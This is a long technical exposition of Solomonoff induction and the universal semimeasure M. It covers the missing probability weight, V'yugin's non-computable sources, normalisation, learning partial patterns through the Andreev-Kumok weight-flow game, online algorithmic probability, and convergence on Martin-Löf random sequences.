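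M can also give too much weight to the wrong hypothesis if a run lasts improbably long. Suppose the true machine stops with probability 1/2 at every step and otherwise writes a one, and the only rival hypothesis, with the same starting weight, writes ones forever. After ten ones, the true hypothesis has 1/1,024 of its rival's weight, so the mixture gives a stop a probability of about 0.05%, although the true probability is still 50%.

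### Sequences that are random for no computable measure

Machines that may stop can produce data that no computable probability measure explains. Some infinite sequences that a probabilistic machine can produce are computable. Others are Turing equivalent to a Martin-Löf random sequence of fair coin flips, which means that a program can compute each sequence from the other. In 1975 Levin asked the mathematician Vladimir V'yugin whether such a machine can produce any other kind of infinite sequence.

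In *Kolmogorov complexity in the USSR (1975–1982)*, V'yugin (2019) recalls finding a probabilistic machine whose output is usually neither computable nor equivalent to a random sequence of fair coin flips. We can make the probability of such an output as close to 1 as we like. Levin and Alexander Zvonkin had already proved that if a non-computable sequence is random for some computable measure, it is equivalent to a random sequence of fair flips. V'yugin's sequences are therefore not random for any computable measure.

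The probability cannot equal 1. If the machine produced endless output with probability 1, its output would follow a computable probability measure, and almost every output would be random for that measure. There must therefore be some chance that the machine stops producing output.

*Degrees of randomized computability* (V'yugin, 2021) gives a general method for building such machines, which assigns the machine an infinite list of tasks. To make the output random for no computable measure, we can have each task be to reach a string to which the i-th measure gives less than a thousandth of the probability that the machine gives it. This is easy for a genuine measure, because the machine can search for a continuation that has extremely low probability under the measure, then send a fixed share of its runs there. If the output completes such tasks for every measure and for every factor in place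 of a thousand, it fails Levin's criterion for randomness under every measure.

Any list of programs for measures contains defective ones, on which the search may never end. The machine cannot identify them, so it puts only 1% of its runs on hold while it searches, and the rest continue. If the search never ends, only the runs on hold stop producing output. If it succeeds, they write the string it found, and 1/99 of the remaining runs, which is again 1% of the original runs, go on hold for another search. After 100 successes every run has completed the task, although the machine never had more than 1% on hold for it at once. Later tasks put smaller shares on hold. In V'yugin's version the shares are at most 1/16, 1/25, 1/36 and so on, which add up to less than 29%, and smaller shares would reduce the total risk further.

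M predicts these sequences almost as well as it predicts data from a computable source. If the machine has a 99% chance of running forever, the possibility that it goes silent adds only 0.015 bits to the bound. By Levin's criterion, whatever number of bits we choose, any computable predictor's total loss at some point exceeds M's by more than that number.

The method also applies to coins. According to *On empirical meaning of randomness with respect to a real parameter* (2008), a machine can produce, with probability as close to 1 as desired, flips of a coin whose bias is not random with respect to any computable measure. The earlier argument that M learns almost every bias applies only when the bias is drawn from a computable distribution, and every such distribution gives the set of these biases probability zero. But M dominates the distribution of the machine's endless runs, so its predictions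 converge to that distribution's predictions, which in turn converge to the bias that the machine drew. M therefore also learns almost every bias that such a machine produces.

### Data on which M expects almost nothing to follow

The sum of M's two probabilities for the next bit tends to 1 on almost every endless run of any such machine, but not on every infinite sequence. In *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011) construct a sequence along which this sum repeatedly falls close to zero.

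They first construct a single finite string z, using an argument that appears as an exercise in a textbook by Ming Li and Paul Vitányi. They choose a number n, start with the empty string, and approximate M from below. Whenever the approximation for one of the current string's two one-bit extensions exceeds 2⁻ⁿ, they append the other bit and continue. Each step leaves behind a branch with weight above 2⁻ⁿ. Since M's total weight is at most 1, there are fewer than 2ⁿ steps, so the string eventually stops growing. The final string is z, and neither of its one-bit extensions has weight above 2⁻ⁿ.

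But M gives z far more weight than this, because a program that contains only n and these instructions writes z and then searches forever. Suppose this program is 114 bits long when n is 200. Then M(z) is at least 2⁻¹¹⁴, while the two extensions together have at most 2⁻¹⁹⁹, so almost all of M's weight on z belongs to programs that write nothing more. M's probabilities for the next bit sum to at most 2⁻⁸⁵, so M's log loss on that bit is at least 85 bits, whether it is a 0 or a 1.

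To get an infinite sequence, Lattimore and colleagues join such strings end to end, with a larger n each time. Earlier strings could weaken the effect of a later one, but only by a limited factor. A program that contains the length of a history x can delete x from the front of any output, and a program that contains x can add it. For any string y, M(xy) is therefore at most 2^(K(length of x)) · M(y) and at least 2^(−K(x)) · M(y), up to constant factors. Writing x first can therefore raise M's probabilities for the bit after y by at most a factor of 2^(K(length of x) + K(x)), up to a constant. For a history of a million bits, the exponent is at most about 1,000,058. If the next string uses n = 1,001,000, M's two probabilities for the bit after it still sum to about 2⁻⁹¹², times a constant. This sum therefore approaches zero at the ends of successive strings, although it may be nearly 1 in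 between.

No machine has a positive probability of producing a sequence with this property, because if one did, M's missing weight would have to tend to zero. The large losses must also come late, because the limit on harm from an adversary implies that M loses at most K(t) bits plus a constant on the bit after t symbols. If we ignore the constant, an 85-bit loss cannot occur before roughly 10²² symbols.

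### Does the missing weight mean that the data will end?

Read literally, M's missing weight is its probability that no more data will come. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) apply this reading to AIXI in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. AIXI is Hutter's theoretical model of an ideal agent, which chooses actions to maximise expected reward under a mixture like M. An agent that receives no further observation cannot act again, so they call this event the agent's death. They prove that a reward-maximising agent behaves exactly as if death were a permanent state with zero reward at every step.

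As a result, the agent's choices depend on where zero lies on the reward scale. Suppose one action earns 0.6 points at every step forever, and another leads to certain death. An agent that knows this chooses the first. If we subtract one point from every reward, staying alive earns −0.4 points per step, and the agent chooses death. If the probabilities summed to 1, the subtraction would never change a decision.

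Martin and colleagues also report that AIXI's estimate of its own risk of death tends to zero as it survives, whatever the true risk is. This happens because, as in the two-hypothesis example above, each further symbol favours hypotheses that never stop. For M, this convergence does not hold on every sequence, since Lattimore and colleagues' construction is an exception. AIXI may also continue to predict that actions it does not take would be deadly.

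Sterkenburg objects that the literal reading conflicts with the common claim that binary sequences can represent any prediction problem. If the data might end, we could represent the end in the sequence, for example by writing a 1 before every data bit and zeros forever after the last one. This is a good objection when something can signal the end. But a machine stuck in an endless search cannot, because no general method distinguishes an endless search from a slow one. Representing such an end in the sequence also weakens M's guarantee. For every n, M's mixture contains a hypothesis that follows the source for n symbols and then signals the end, so M loses at most about K(n) bits more than the source does when the data end after n symbols. If the data instead stop without a signal, M loses at most a constant number of bits more than the source.

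### Or that M does not know what follows?

In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) say they know of no strong argument that the missing weight tends to match a real chance of death. They propose reading it as complete ignorance about what comes next. A semimeasure then represents a set of probability measures, each of which distributes the missing weight differently over the possible continuations.

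One of their examples is a source that loses half its weight before the first bit and otherwise produces fair coin flips. Suppose a contract pays $3 if the first bit is 1 and $1 if it is 0. If the missing half is the probability that no data will come, in which case the contract pays nothing, the expected value is (1/4 × $3) + (1/4 × $1), or $1. If we rescale the probabilities to 1/2 each, it is $2. Under the ignorance reading, the probability of a 1 can be anything from 1/4 to 3/4, so the expected value can range from $1.50 to $2.50.

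Wyeth and Hutter calculate a single value with the Choquet integral, which divides the payment into layers and multiplies each layer by the weight of the event in which the contract pays it. The contract pays the first dollar whatever the bit is, so this dollar has a weight of 1. It pays the other two only if the bit is 1, which has a weight of 1/4. The total is $1 + (1/4 × $2), or $1.50, which is the lowest expected value in the range. The Choquet integral gives the lowest value for any bounded payment, so using it means assuming the worst about the missing weight.

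The choice between the two readings can reverse a decision. In another of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, an agent can take one safe point at every step or try for two points, with a 50% risk that everything ends before it receives them. A point at step t is worth 2⁻ᵗ. Always choosing the safe point is worth 1 in total, and always taking the risk is worth 2/3 if the end means no more points. But if the only possible rewards are one and two points, the worst continuation still gives one point per step. The Choquet integral assigns the missing weight to this continuation, which raises the value of always taking the risk to 4/3, so the agent should prefer it.

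The two calculations agree if zero is also a possible reward, because the worst continuation then gives zero reward. Wyeth and Hutter prove this for any finite set of non-negative rewards that includes zero, and so recover the standard definition of value in AIXI's theory. With negative rewards, the worst continuation is worse than the end of the data, so the two calculations no longer agree. In general, a Choquet integral cannot represent the values of an agent that treats the missing weight as death.

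The ignorance reading has one technical advantage. If the payment is continuous, meaning that late symbols can change it only slightly, and a program can approximate both the payment and the semimeasure from below, then a program can also approximate the Choquet value from below. Under the death reading, a program generally cannot approximate the value from below if rewards can be negative. Wyeth and Hutter concede that ignorance alone does not justify assuming the worst, and suggest that a philosophically justified normalisation might be better.

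### Normalise M, or mix only measures?

To get predictions that sum to 1, we can either normalise M or start with a mixture of computable probability measures, which leaves out the defective hypotheses. Both methods satisfy Solomonoff's theorem. Sterkenburg argues that once we accept an incomputable predictor, it is unclear why we shouldn't choose the mixture. Its definition is simpler, and it assumes only that a computable measure produced the data, which seems more natural to him than assuming a machine that may stop producing output.

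Computability gives no reason to prefer normalised M or a mixture of measures, because both can be limit-computable. M's conditional probabilities are themselves only limit-computable, so, as Lattimore and colleagues point out, predicting with normalised M is no harder than predicting with M. The mixture needs a list of computable measures, which no ordinary program can produce but a program with a halting oracle can. It takes each candidate program that is supposed to return next-bit probabilities and checks whether it returns one after every string of length 0, 1, 2 and so on. If the candidate fails at some length, the oracle program replaces all its predictions from that length on with 1/2. Candidates that never fail are unchanged, and the rest still give computable measures, because they predict like a fair coin after finitely many symbols. It is enough to list measures with rational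 next-bit probabilities, since these dominate all the other computable measures. The resulting mixture is limit-computable, as is anything a program can compute with a halting oracle.

A mixture of computable measures and normalised M behave differently on V'yugin's source. V'yugin's machine usually produces a sequence that is random for no computable measure. Every computable measure gives the set of such sequences probability zero, so the mixture does too, after every history. The mixture therefore does not merge strongly with the source, although its next-bit predictions may still be good. Normalised M does merge with it, because normalisation preserves M's dominance over the machine's endless runs. Normalisation also lets the predictor learn some partial patterns that M can miss.

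Whether this favours normalised M depends on whether sources like V'yugin's matter outside mathematics. V'yugin describes his construction as a natural process whose output no computable measure can explain. But it is an elaborate machine designed to make every computable measure fail in turn, and he gives no physical example.

Normalisation is also flawed because it corrects only for weight missing at the next symbol. Suppose a machine writes a random first bit. After a 0, it stops with probability 0.9 and otherwise writes forever, and after a 1, it always writes forever. No weight is missing at the first bit, so rescaling leaves both probabilities at 1/2. But only one in eleven of the endless runs begins with 0, so someone who knows that the data will continue forever should give a 0 a probability of about 9%.

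We can avoid this flaw by using only the runs of the universal machine that never end. We obtain M̄ from M in the same way as ν̄ from ν, then divide it by its total weight and use the result to predict. Hölzl and Porter show that, for every machine, M̄ is at least some fixed positive fraction of ν̄, so this predictor also covers V'yugin's source. However, it is harder to approximate than normalised M. A program with a halting oracle can approximate M̄ from above by summing M over longer and longer extensions, but it cannot in general tell how much further the sum will fall.

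## Can it learn a pattern in part of a sequence when the rest is arbitrary?

Normalised M eventually predicts every bit that a computable rule determines, whatever the other bits are. Unnormalised M can fail to converge on these bits. Even normalised M may converge so slowly that its errors add up to infinity, although the sum of their squares is always finite.

### Repeated bits and labelled data

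In a sequence such as 00 11 00 00 11 00…, every even-numbered bit repeats the one before it, and the odd-numbered bits are arbitrary. If an adversary or V'yugin's machine supplies the odd bits, the sequence may have no computable source, and Solomonoff's theorem gives no bound on prediction error, even for the repeated bits.

The regret bound still holds, but it covers the odd and even bits together. Suppose a competitor with a 50-bit description gives each odd bit probability 1/2 and correctly predicts every even bit with certainty. It loses 500,000 bits on the first million bits of the sequence, so M loses at most 500,050. If M loses 500,000 on the odd bits, it can lose only 50 on the even ones. But M may lose only 400,000 on the odd bits, because it can exploit some regularities that no computable predictor can. The bound then allows it to lose up to 100,050 on the even ones.

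Labelling data is a problem of the same form. Lattimore and colleagues describe a sequence that alternates between the image of a character and the code for that character. A simple rule may connect each image to its code, but there is no reason to expect a simple or even computable distribution to generate the images. The preprint *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification* (Bauwens and Kuznetsov, 2026) gives the example of sorting films into colour and black-and-white, where the rule is short but any realistic distribution over films would be very complex. Where Solomonoff's theorem applies, its bound on the total squared error depends on the complexity of both the rule and the source of the films. If the rule takes 500 bits and the source takes a billion, the bound is about 347 million, compared with 173 for the rule alone.

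Marcus Hutter asked in 2004 whether M learns such patterns, and Lattimore and colleagues published the first answer in 2011.

### Why a violation of the pattern gets little weight

We can describe a computable sub-pattern by a function f that takes the history as input and outputs either the next bit or no prediction. Lattimore and colleagues assume that f is total, meaning it gives one of these outputs for every possible history. They prove that if f makes infinitely many predictions on a sequence and all of them are correct, normalised M's probability for the correct bit tends to 1 at the positions where f predicts. The theorem holds even if the remaining bits are arbitrary, but it doesn't cover M's predictions of those bits.

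The proof bounds the weight of a wrong bit. Let h be the history before a bit that f predicts, and let h′ be h followed by the wrong bit. M(h′) is the weight of all programs whose output begins with h′. We can convert each of these programs into one that runs the original, checks every output bit against f, and halts at the first violation. Because h obeys the pattern, the converted program halts after printing exactly h′. It needs no extra bits to mark its end, since it stops reading input when the violation occurs.

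Programs that halt have much less weight to share than programs in general. By a theorem of Levin, the total weight of all self-delimiting programs that print x and halt is 2^(−K(x)), up to a constant factor. M(h′) is therefore at most a constant times 2^(−K(h′)). Flipping the last bit of a string changes its complexity by at most a constant, so we can replace h′ by hb in this bound. Normalised M divides M(h′) by M(h0) + M(h1), which is at least M(hb), so its probability for the wrong bit is at most

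c · 2^(−K(hb)) / M(hb), where c depends on f but not on h.

This fraction compares the programs that print hb and halt with all the programs whose output begins with hb. On a sequence of zeros it tends to zero. M gives n zeros at least the weight of a program that prints zeros forever, which does not depend on n, whereas the programs that print n zeros and halt have a weight of about 2^(−K(n)), which tends to zero as n grows. Andreev and Kumok mention in *The sum 2^(KM(x)−K(x)) over all prefixes x of some binary sequence* (2014) that the fraction stays above a fixed positive number for n zeros followed by a one, however large n is (KM(x) stands for −log₂ M(x)). But these strings are not successive beginnings of a single infinite sequence. The proof needs a lemma that the fraction tends to zero along every infinite sequence.

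Lattimore and colleagues took this lemma from an unpublished 2010 note by Steffen Lempp, Joseph Miller, Selwyn Ng and Dan Turetsky. Andreev and Kumok obtained a copy from Miller and report the same result, but Bauwens and Kuznetsov looked for a public version and found none. So for fifteen years most readers could not check the theorem in full. The lemma also does not specify how quickly the fraction shrinks, so the theorem came without a rate of convergence.

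The theorem also holds when f is not total, as long as f responds to every history that occurs. Suppose the data consists of programs that halt, each followed by the first bit of its output. A rule that runs each program and reports this bit would never respond to a program that runs forever, but no such program appears in the data. Normalised M therefore learns to predict the output bits, even if nobody could predict which program comes next.

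### How unnormalised M can fail

Lattimore and colleagues prove the negative result by writing every bit of a sequence twice. They use the sequence described earlier, on which M's two probabilities for the next bit repeatedly add up to almost zero.

At a point where nearly all of M's weight belongs to programs that print the first n bits and then stop printing, we can convert each of these programs into one for the doubled sequence. The converted program prints each bit as soon as it arrives, but prints the second copy only when the next bit arrives. No bit arrives after the nth, so the program stops printing just before the nth bit's second copy. Conversion reduces a program's weight only by a fixed factor. Conversely, deleting the second copies turns any program for the doubled sequence into one for the original, so M's weight on the doubled sequence is at most a constant times its weight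 on the original. The share of M's weight belonging to programs that stop printing is therefore at least a fixed fraction as large on the doubled sequence as on the original, where it repeatedly comes close to 100%.

If that fraction is 1/20, M repeatedly gives almost 5% of its weight to silence just before a bit that repeats the last one, so its probability for the correct bit cannot converge to 1. However, almost none of the shortfall goes to the wrong bit. Lattimore and colleagues point out that the correct bit's probability stays above some positive number, so M's best guess is eventually always right. Normalisation removes the shortfall. For example, if M gives the correct bit 60%, the wrong bit 0.1% and silence the rest, normalised M gives the correct bit 99.8%.

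This was unexpected, because earlier theorems about M's predictions held with or without normalisation. The failure may also depend on which universal semimeasure we use. Lattimore and colleagues define M by random programs on a universal machine, and Bauwens and Kuznetsov think the result holds for some other universal semimeasures but not all.

### A game of weights and flows

Bauwens and Kuznetsov use a game to find out how quickly normalised M converges. Andreev and Kumok devised the game to study the fraction 2^(−K(x))/M(x). Two players, Alice and Bob, play on the tree of all binary strings, in which each string x branches into x0 and x1. Alice has one unit of weight, and on each turn she may add some of it to any strings. Bob has one unit of flow, which starts at the empty string. He may increase the flow through any string, but the flow through x must always be at least the total flow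 through x0 and x1. Neither player can undo a move.

Alice wants the ratios of weight to flow to have a large sum along some path down the tree. Her weight on x represents the weight M gives to breaking the pattern immediately after x. Bob's flow represents a semimeasure that always obeys the pattern, so each ratio represents an error.

Andreev and Kumok show in a few moves how Alice can force a sum above 1. She begins by putting 1/4 on the string 0 and 1/4 on the string 00. Bob has three kinds of reply:

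- If he sends less than 1/2 through 0, even less than 1/2 can reach 00. Both ratios are above 1/2, so their sum is above 1.
- If he sends more than 1/2 through 0, less than 1/2 remains for the string 1. Alice puts her remaining 1/2 there, and the ratio at 1 is above 1.
- If he sends exactly 1/2 through 0, he must send all of it on to 00 to keep the sum there at 1. Alice then puts her remaining 1/2 on 01. Bob can send at most 1/2 there, because the other half is committed to 00. The ratio at 01 is at least 1 and the ratio at 0 is at least 1/4, so the sum is at least 5/4.

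Alice wins because Bob has to commit flow before he knows where her last 1/2 will go. If she had to place all her weight first, he could divide the flow at every branch in proportion to the weight below it, and no path would have a sum above 1. With weights of 1/4 on 0, 1/4 on 00 and 1/2 on 01, for example, he would send all the flow through 0, then 1/3 to 00 and 2/3 to 01, which would give both paths a sum of 1.

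### Bob's strategy, and why squares help

Bob cannot stop the sum of the ratios from growing, but he can limit how many large ratios occur on one path. Suppose he only wants to prevent two strings on the same path from both having a ratio above 1/2. Whenever two do, he sends flow through both until one of the ratios falls to 1/2. After Alice's opening above, he sends 1/2 through 0 to 00, which makes both ratios 1/2. If Alice then puts 1/2 on 01, he does nothing, because 01 is the only string on its path with a ratio above 1/2.

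Bob never runs out of flow. A string's excess is the amount by which its weight exceeds half its flow. The total excess never exceeds Alice's total weight, which is at most 1. Each unit of flow Bob sends lowers the excess of two strings by half a unit each, or one unit in total, so he needs at most one unit of flow.

The same argument works for other thresholds. Bauwens and Kuznetsov let Bob run many versions of the strategy at once, so that any path has fewer than 4 strings with a ratio above 1/2, fewer than 24 above 1/4, fewer than 96 above 1/8, fewer than 320 above 1/16, and so on. These versions need at most 1/2, 1/6, 1/12, 1/20, … of a unit of flow, so together they need at most one unit.

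Along any path, fewer than 24 ratios lie between 1/4 and 1/2, so their squares add up to less than 24 × 1/4 = 6. The limits for the next groups are 96 × 1/16 = 6, then 5, then 3.75 and so on, and the sum over all the groups is finite. Without squaring, the limits for the same groups are 12, 24, 40 and so on, and their sum is infinite. The few ratios above 1/2 might be enormous, so Bob reserves half of his flow to match Alice's weights. This keeps every ratio at or below 2 and at most doubles the other ratios. The squares on any path then add up to at most 268, however long the game lasts. Any power above 1 also gives a finite total, but that total grows without limit as the power approaches 1.

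### From a strategy to a bound on errors

To turn Bob's strategy into a theorem about M, we have a program play Alice. The program approximates M from below, ignores Bob, and increases Alice's weights to match M's growing weight on violations of the pattern. Bob responds with his strategy. A program can compute both players' moves, so the limit of Bob's flow is a lower semicomputable semimeasure B. Describing B requires only the pattern and a fixed set of instructions, so K(B) exceeds the pattern's complexity K by at most a constant.

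The strategy guarantees a sum of at most 268 for the squared ratios of M's weight on each violation to B's weight on the correct continuation. Normalised M's error has M's own weight in the denominator instead of B's. By dominance, M's weight is at least 2^(−K) times B's, up to a constant. Each error is therefore at most about 2^K times the corresponding ratio, and the squared errors add up to at most 268 · 4^K times a constant. For K = 20, this is about 3 × 10¹⁴ times the constant. Bauwens and Kuznetsov state the bound in terms of the length k of an ordinary program for the pattern. Their bound is of order k⁴ · 4^k for the sum of squared errors, and k^(2γ) · 2^(γk) for the sum of errors raised to a power γ above 1.

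The bound is enormous, but it is the same for every sequence that obeys the pattern, however the free bits are chosen. A wrong guess has a squared error of at least 1/4, so the number of wrong guesses normalised M makes on the pattern is at most four times the bound.

With this result, the 2011 theorem no longer depends on the unpublished note. Errors whose squares have a finite sum must tend to zero, which proves convergence for every total rule. The missing lemma also follows from the game. If Alice's weights approximate 2^(−K(x)), which add up to at most 1, Bob's strategy shows that the squares of 2^(−K(x))/M(x) have a finite sum along every sequence. The fraction therefore tends to zero, as the lemma states, so the extension to rules that respond only on the actual sequence holds too.

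### Errors that add up to infinity

A good strategy for Alice gives a lower bound on M's errors. This time the program that approximates M plays Bob. Alice's weights are then lower semicomputable, so M gives violations of the pattern at least a fixed fraction of the weight she gives them. If she can force large sums against every opponent, the sums of M's errors must also be large.

Andreev and Kumok build such a strategy in stages. Suppose Alice can already force a sum of s. To force s + ε, she puts weight ε on the string 0 and divides the rest into n equal parts. She then plays small copies of the old strategy at n different places below 0, one after another. Bob has to send flow to each place or lose there. But if he sends too much through 0 early on, little remains for the string 1, and Alice moves there with all her unused weight. This threat keeps the flow through 0 low during the early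 copies, so the weight ε on 0 produces a ratio much larger than ε.

Alice gains little at each stage. Bauwens and Kuznetsov calculate that from s = 1, she can gain 1/16 by playing at 32 places. In general, she gains about 2^(−4s) by playing at about 2^(5s) places. To reach a sum of s, she needs strings whose length is exponential in s, so on strings of length N she can force a sum of order log N.

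It follows that for some computable pattern, there are infinitely many strings on which normalised M's errors add up to at least a constant times

log N / (log log N)², where N is the length of the string.

The divisor appears because Alice's strategy depends on N, and M's weight on her violations is smaller when N takes more bits to describe. With base-2 logarithms and N = 2^1,024, the expression is 1,024/100, or about 10. Bauwens and Kuznetsov also prove an upper bound of order k² · 2^k · (log N)² · (log log N)² for the first N bits. The true rate for the worst sequences is therefore roughly between log N and (log N)².

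If every bit of a sequence is written twice, the second copies follow such a pattern. Andreev and Kumok join finite games end to end to build an infinite sequence for which the sum of 2^(−K(x))/M(x) over its prefixes x is infinite. They show that this sequence can be the membership sequence of a recursively enumerable set. When each of its bits is written twice, normalised M's errors on the second copies add up to infinity. This sum grows slowly, because by Barzdins's lemma M's total loss on the first N bits of the membership sequence of a recursively enumerable set is only of order log N.

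The errors come from programs that follow the data up to some point and then deviate. On a sequence of ones, M gives these programs noticeable weight only at the rare positions that are easy to describe. When half of the bits are free, whoever chooses them can steer the sequence through many more histories where describing the exact history is almost as easy as describing some sequence that begins with it. M gives some weight to a violation of the pattern after each of these histories.

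### Learning to classify

Bauwens and Kuznetsov prove a much better bound for classifiers. Let f be a rule that labels every input 0 or 1, and suppose that a k-bit program computes f within a time limit fixed in advance, which can be any computable function of k and the input's length. The inputs are arbitrary strings, written in a code that shows where each one ends. The bound for squared errors on the labels is then of order k³ (log k)⁴ instead of k⁴ · 4^k. For k = 100, this is about 2 billion instead of 10⁶⁸, though both figures leave out a constant, which for classifiers depends on the time limit.

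The factor of 4^k came from having to describe the pattern to Bob. He doesn't need that description if he plays against all classifiers of fewer than k bits at once, since then he only has to know k. If he rounds k up to the next power of two, he only has to know the exponent. For k = 1,000, he rounds up to 1,024, and the exponent is 10. The time limit makes it possible to play against all the classifiers, because a program can list every candidate and replace the answers of any that take too long. Without a limit, no program could list all the total classifiers and nothing else, by the diagonal argument.

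Instead of playing against each of the 2^k classifiers separately, Bob groups them so that he divides his flow among only k games, which makes the bound polynomial. The grouping uses an idea from the halving algorithm, which predicts by majority vote. If one of eight classifiers is always right and we follow the majority of those that have made no mistakes, each wrong guess eliminates at least half of them, so we make at most three wrong guesses. Bob's first game likewise follows the most popular label after every input. When a classifier disagrees, he moves it to another game with the others that chose the less popular label, where he again follows the majority. Each move at least halves the number of classifiers that share a history, so k games are enough.

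The proof also works for labels of any fixed length. Bauwens and Kuznetsov do not know how to extend it to rules whose outputs can be arbitrarily long.

The improvement applies only when the errors are raised to a power above 1. The sum of the plain errors can grow without limit even for a classifier that labels every input 0. For infinitely many N, there are N inputs on which normalised M's probabilities for the label 1 add up to at least a constant times log N/(log log N)².

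### Leaving the inputs without probabilities

M has to predict the inputs as well as the labels, so a hypothesis can gain weight by predicting the inputs well, and this can distort M's predictions of the labels. Suppose a mixture contains two hypotheses. The first has 99% of the weight, always gives the right label, and treats every input bit as a coin flip. The second has 1% of the weight, predicts the next ten input bits with certainty, and will then give the wrong label. If those ten bits occur, the second hypothesis gains a factor of 1,024 on the first and now has 91% of the weight, so the mixture predicts the wrong label.

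"Online" algorithmic probability avoids this by giving the inputs no probabilities at all. Chernov, Shen and colleagues, in *On-line probability, complexity and randomness*, introduce the idea with a tournament in which a referee tosses a coin before every game. We expect the tosses to be random given everything that happened before them, but we have no probability distribution for the games. An online semimeasure therefore assigns a value P to each list of inputs and labels x₁, b₁, x₂, b₂, …, under two rules. Adding an input leaves the value unchanged:

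P(x₁, b₁, …, xₙ, bₙ, xₙ₊₁) = P(x₁, b₁, …, xₙ, bₙ).

After each input, the values that an online semimeasure P gives to the labels 0 and 1 add up to at most its value before the label. Chernov and colleagues show that every lower semicomputable online semimeasure corresponds to a machine that reads one input, uses random bits either to print a label or to print nothing more, and reads the next input only after printing a label. P is the probability that the machine would print the given labels if it received the given inputs. They also choose one of these machines at random and simulate it, which yields a universal online semimeasure that dominates all the others.

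In the two-hypothesis example, an online mixture leaves the weights at 99% and 1% when the inputs arrive. Its total error on the labels is at most ln(1/0.99), or about 0.01.

The same argument works for the universal online semimeasure. If a classifier f has complexity k, the semimeasure gives the correct labels a value of at least 2^(−k), up to a constant factor, for any inputs and any number of them. Reading an input doesn't change this value, so it equals the product of the probabilities given to each correct label in turn. The total error is therefore at most k ln 2 plus a constant, as in the theorem for a deterministic source. For a 20-bit classifier, this is about 13.9 plus the constant. The bound holds for plain errors, without normalisation or a time limit. Bauwens and Kuznetsov use it to show that online probability can have bounded total error on inputs where normalised M's total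 error grows without limit. AIXI's model of its environment is also an online semimeasure, with the agent's actions as the inputs.

The improvement requires someone to mark in advance which bits are inputs and which are labels. Normalised M can find a pattern without this marking, and so can some forecasters built for incomplete hypotheses.

Online prediction is not better for every kind of structure, either. Bauwens (2013), in *Asymmetry of the Kolmogorov complexity of online predicting odd and even bits*, compares the task to learning a play, where two actors who each have to know only their own half of a dialogue may together need far more study than one person who learns the whole script. He constructs a sequence for which the shortest online programs for the odd bits and for the even bits are together longer than the shortest program for the whole sequence, by at least 0.207 bits per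 symbol, apart from logarithmic terms. Program length and log loss also agree up to logarithmic terms. On a million bits of this sequence, separate online predictors for the two halves therefore lose about 207,000 bits more than M in total, so on one of the halves M must lose at least roughly 100,000 fewer bits. Swapping the two bits in each pair removes the difference, because each even bit, together with the earlier history, is enough to compute the odd bit before it.

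### The questions from 2011

Lattimore and colleagues left open whether normalised M's errors on a pattern add up to at most a constant times the complexity of the rule, as they do for a fully computable sequence. The errors can have an infinite sum even when the rule only repeats a bit, so no such bound holds. Online probability does satisfy a bound of this form, but only for labels at marked positions.

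Their question of whether normalised M can learn random patterns is still open. Suppose each even bit repeats the one before it with probability 90%, and the odd bits are arbitrary. Both proofs of convergence treat a violation as the end of a program's agreement with the rule, but here a violation is one of the possible outcomes. Online probability can learn the even bits if they are marked as labels. For any fixed inputs, the labels have a definite distribution that the universal online semimeasure dominates, and the rest of the proof of Solomonoff's theorem applies unchanged.

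The third question concerns rules that may never answer for some of the histories that occur. In the halting sequence, for example, a rule could run each program and predict a 1 if it halts. It would be right whenever it answered, but it would run forever before every 0. The proof has to find the first place where a program's output violates the rule. It fails for rules like this one because a rule that has not yet answered at an earlier position might still do so and reveal a violation there. Lattimore and colleagues suspect that the theorem is false in this case, but nobody has settled it.

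Bauwens and Kuznetsov's 2026 results leave open whether a bound polynomial in k holds for patterns in general, as it does for classifiers with a time limit. Bob's method of grouping the classifiers requires them all to predict at the same positions, but two arbitrary patterns may fix different bits after the same history.

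## Do the predictions converge on every random sequence, or only on almost every one?

M's predictions converge on almost every random sequence, but not on all of them. Even when the source is a fair coin, M's probabilities don't converge to 1/2 on some sequences that pass every effective test of randomness. Other predictors converge on all such sequences, but their known error bounds are far worse and they lack some of M's other guarantees.

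### Which sequences count as random

Solomonoff's theorem guarantees convergence with probability 1. A fair coin gives every infinite sequence probability zero, so the theorem doesn't guarantee convergence on any particular one. Some exceptions are unavoidable, because the coin could land 0 forever, and the probability M assigns to the next 0 would then approach 1 instead of 1/2. This hardly counts against M, since nobody who saw such data would believe that the coin was fair. A more reasonable requirement is that M converge on every sequence that looks typical of its source.

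Martin-Löf randomness makes "typical" precise. There are only countably many effective tests, and each excludes a set of probability zero, so with probability 1 a source produces a sequence that passes them all. By Levin's criterion, a sequence is random for a computable measure μ if, for some constant c, M's weight on the first n symbols never exceeds c times μ's. M's total log loss is then never more than log₂ c bits below that of a forecaster who knows μ. The smallest possible value of log₂ c is the sequence's randomness deficiency. Hutter and Muchnik point out that asking whether M converges on these sequences is especially natural, because M can be used to define them.

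For some years the predictions seemed to converge on every random sequence, because Li and Vitányi's textbook contained a proof that they did. Hutter (2003), in *An Open Problem Regarding the Convergence of Universal A Priori Probability*, asked whether the textbook result was true. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, a later survey, reports that the proof had a gap, and that Hutter and Muchnik showed in 2004 that it could not be fixed.

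### Why nearly equal losses do not force agreement

On a random sequence, M's total loss stays within a constant of the informed forecaster's. Dominance limits how much larger M's loss can be, and Levin's criterion limits how much smaller it can be. But this doesn't guarantee that their predictions converge. Suppose one forecaster always gives the actual bit probability 1/2, and another gives it 2/3 and 3/8 alternately. Since 2/3 × 3/8 = 1/4, their total losses are equal after every second bit, although their predictions never agree.

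If both forecasters are computable, this cannot continue forever on a sequence that is random for both. A third forecaster could average their predictions, assigning the actual bits probabilities of 7/12 and 7/16. Their product is 49/192, slightly more than the 1/4 that each of the others assigns, so the third forecaster gains about 0.03 bits on them every two steps, or about 15,000 bits in a million steps. M dominates this forecaster, so M would also get ahead of the other two without limit, contradicting Levin's criterion. Vladimir Vovk proved in 1987 that the predictions of two computable measures must converge to each other on any sequence that is random for both.

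The argument fails when one of the forecasters is M. M's predictions are only limit-computable, so the mixture need not contain a forecaster that averages them with the true probabilities.

### A random sequence that misleads M

Hutter and Muchnik use the random sequence described earlier, whose nth bit is 0 if this keeps M's weight on the first n bits at or below 2⁻ⁿ, and 1 otherwise. The bits of this sequence, α, can be read as the binary digits of a number between 0 and 1. A program can approximate this number from below by applying the rule to its current estimate of M. As that estimate rises, the first digit to change always changes from 0 to 1, so the approximation never decreases.

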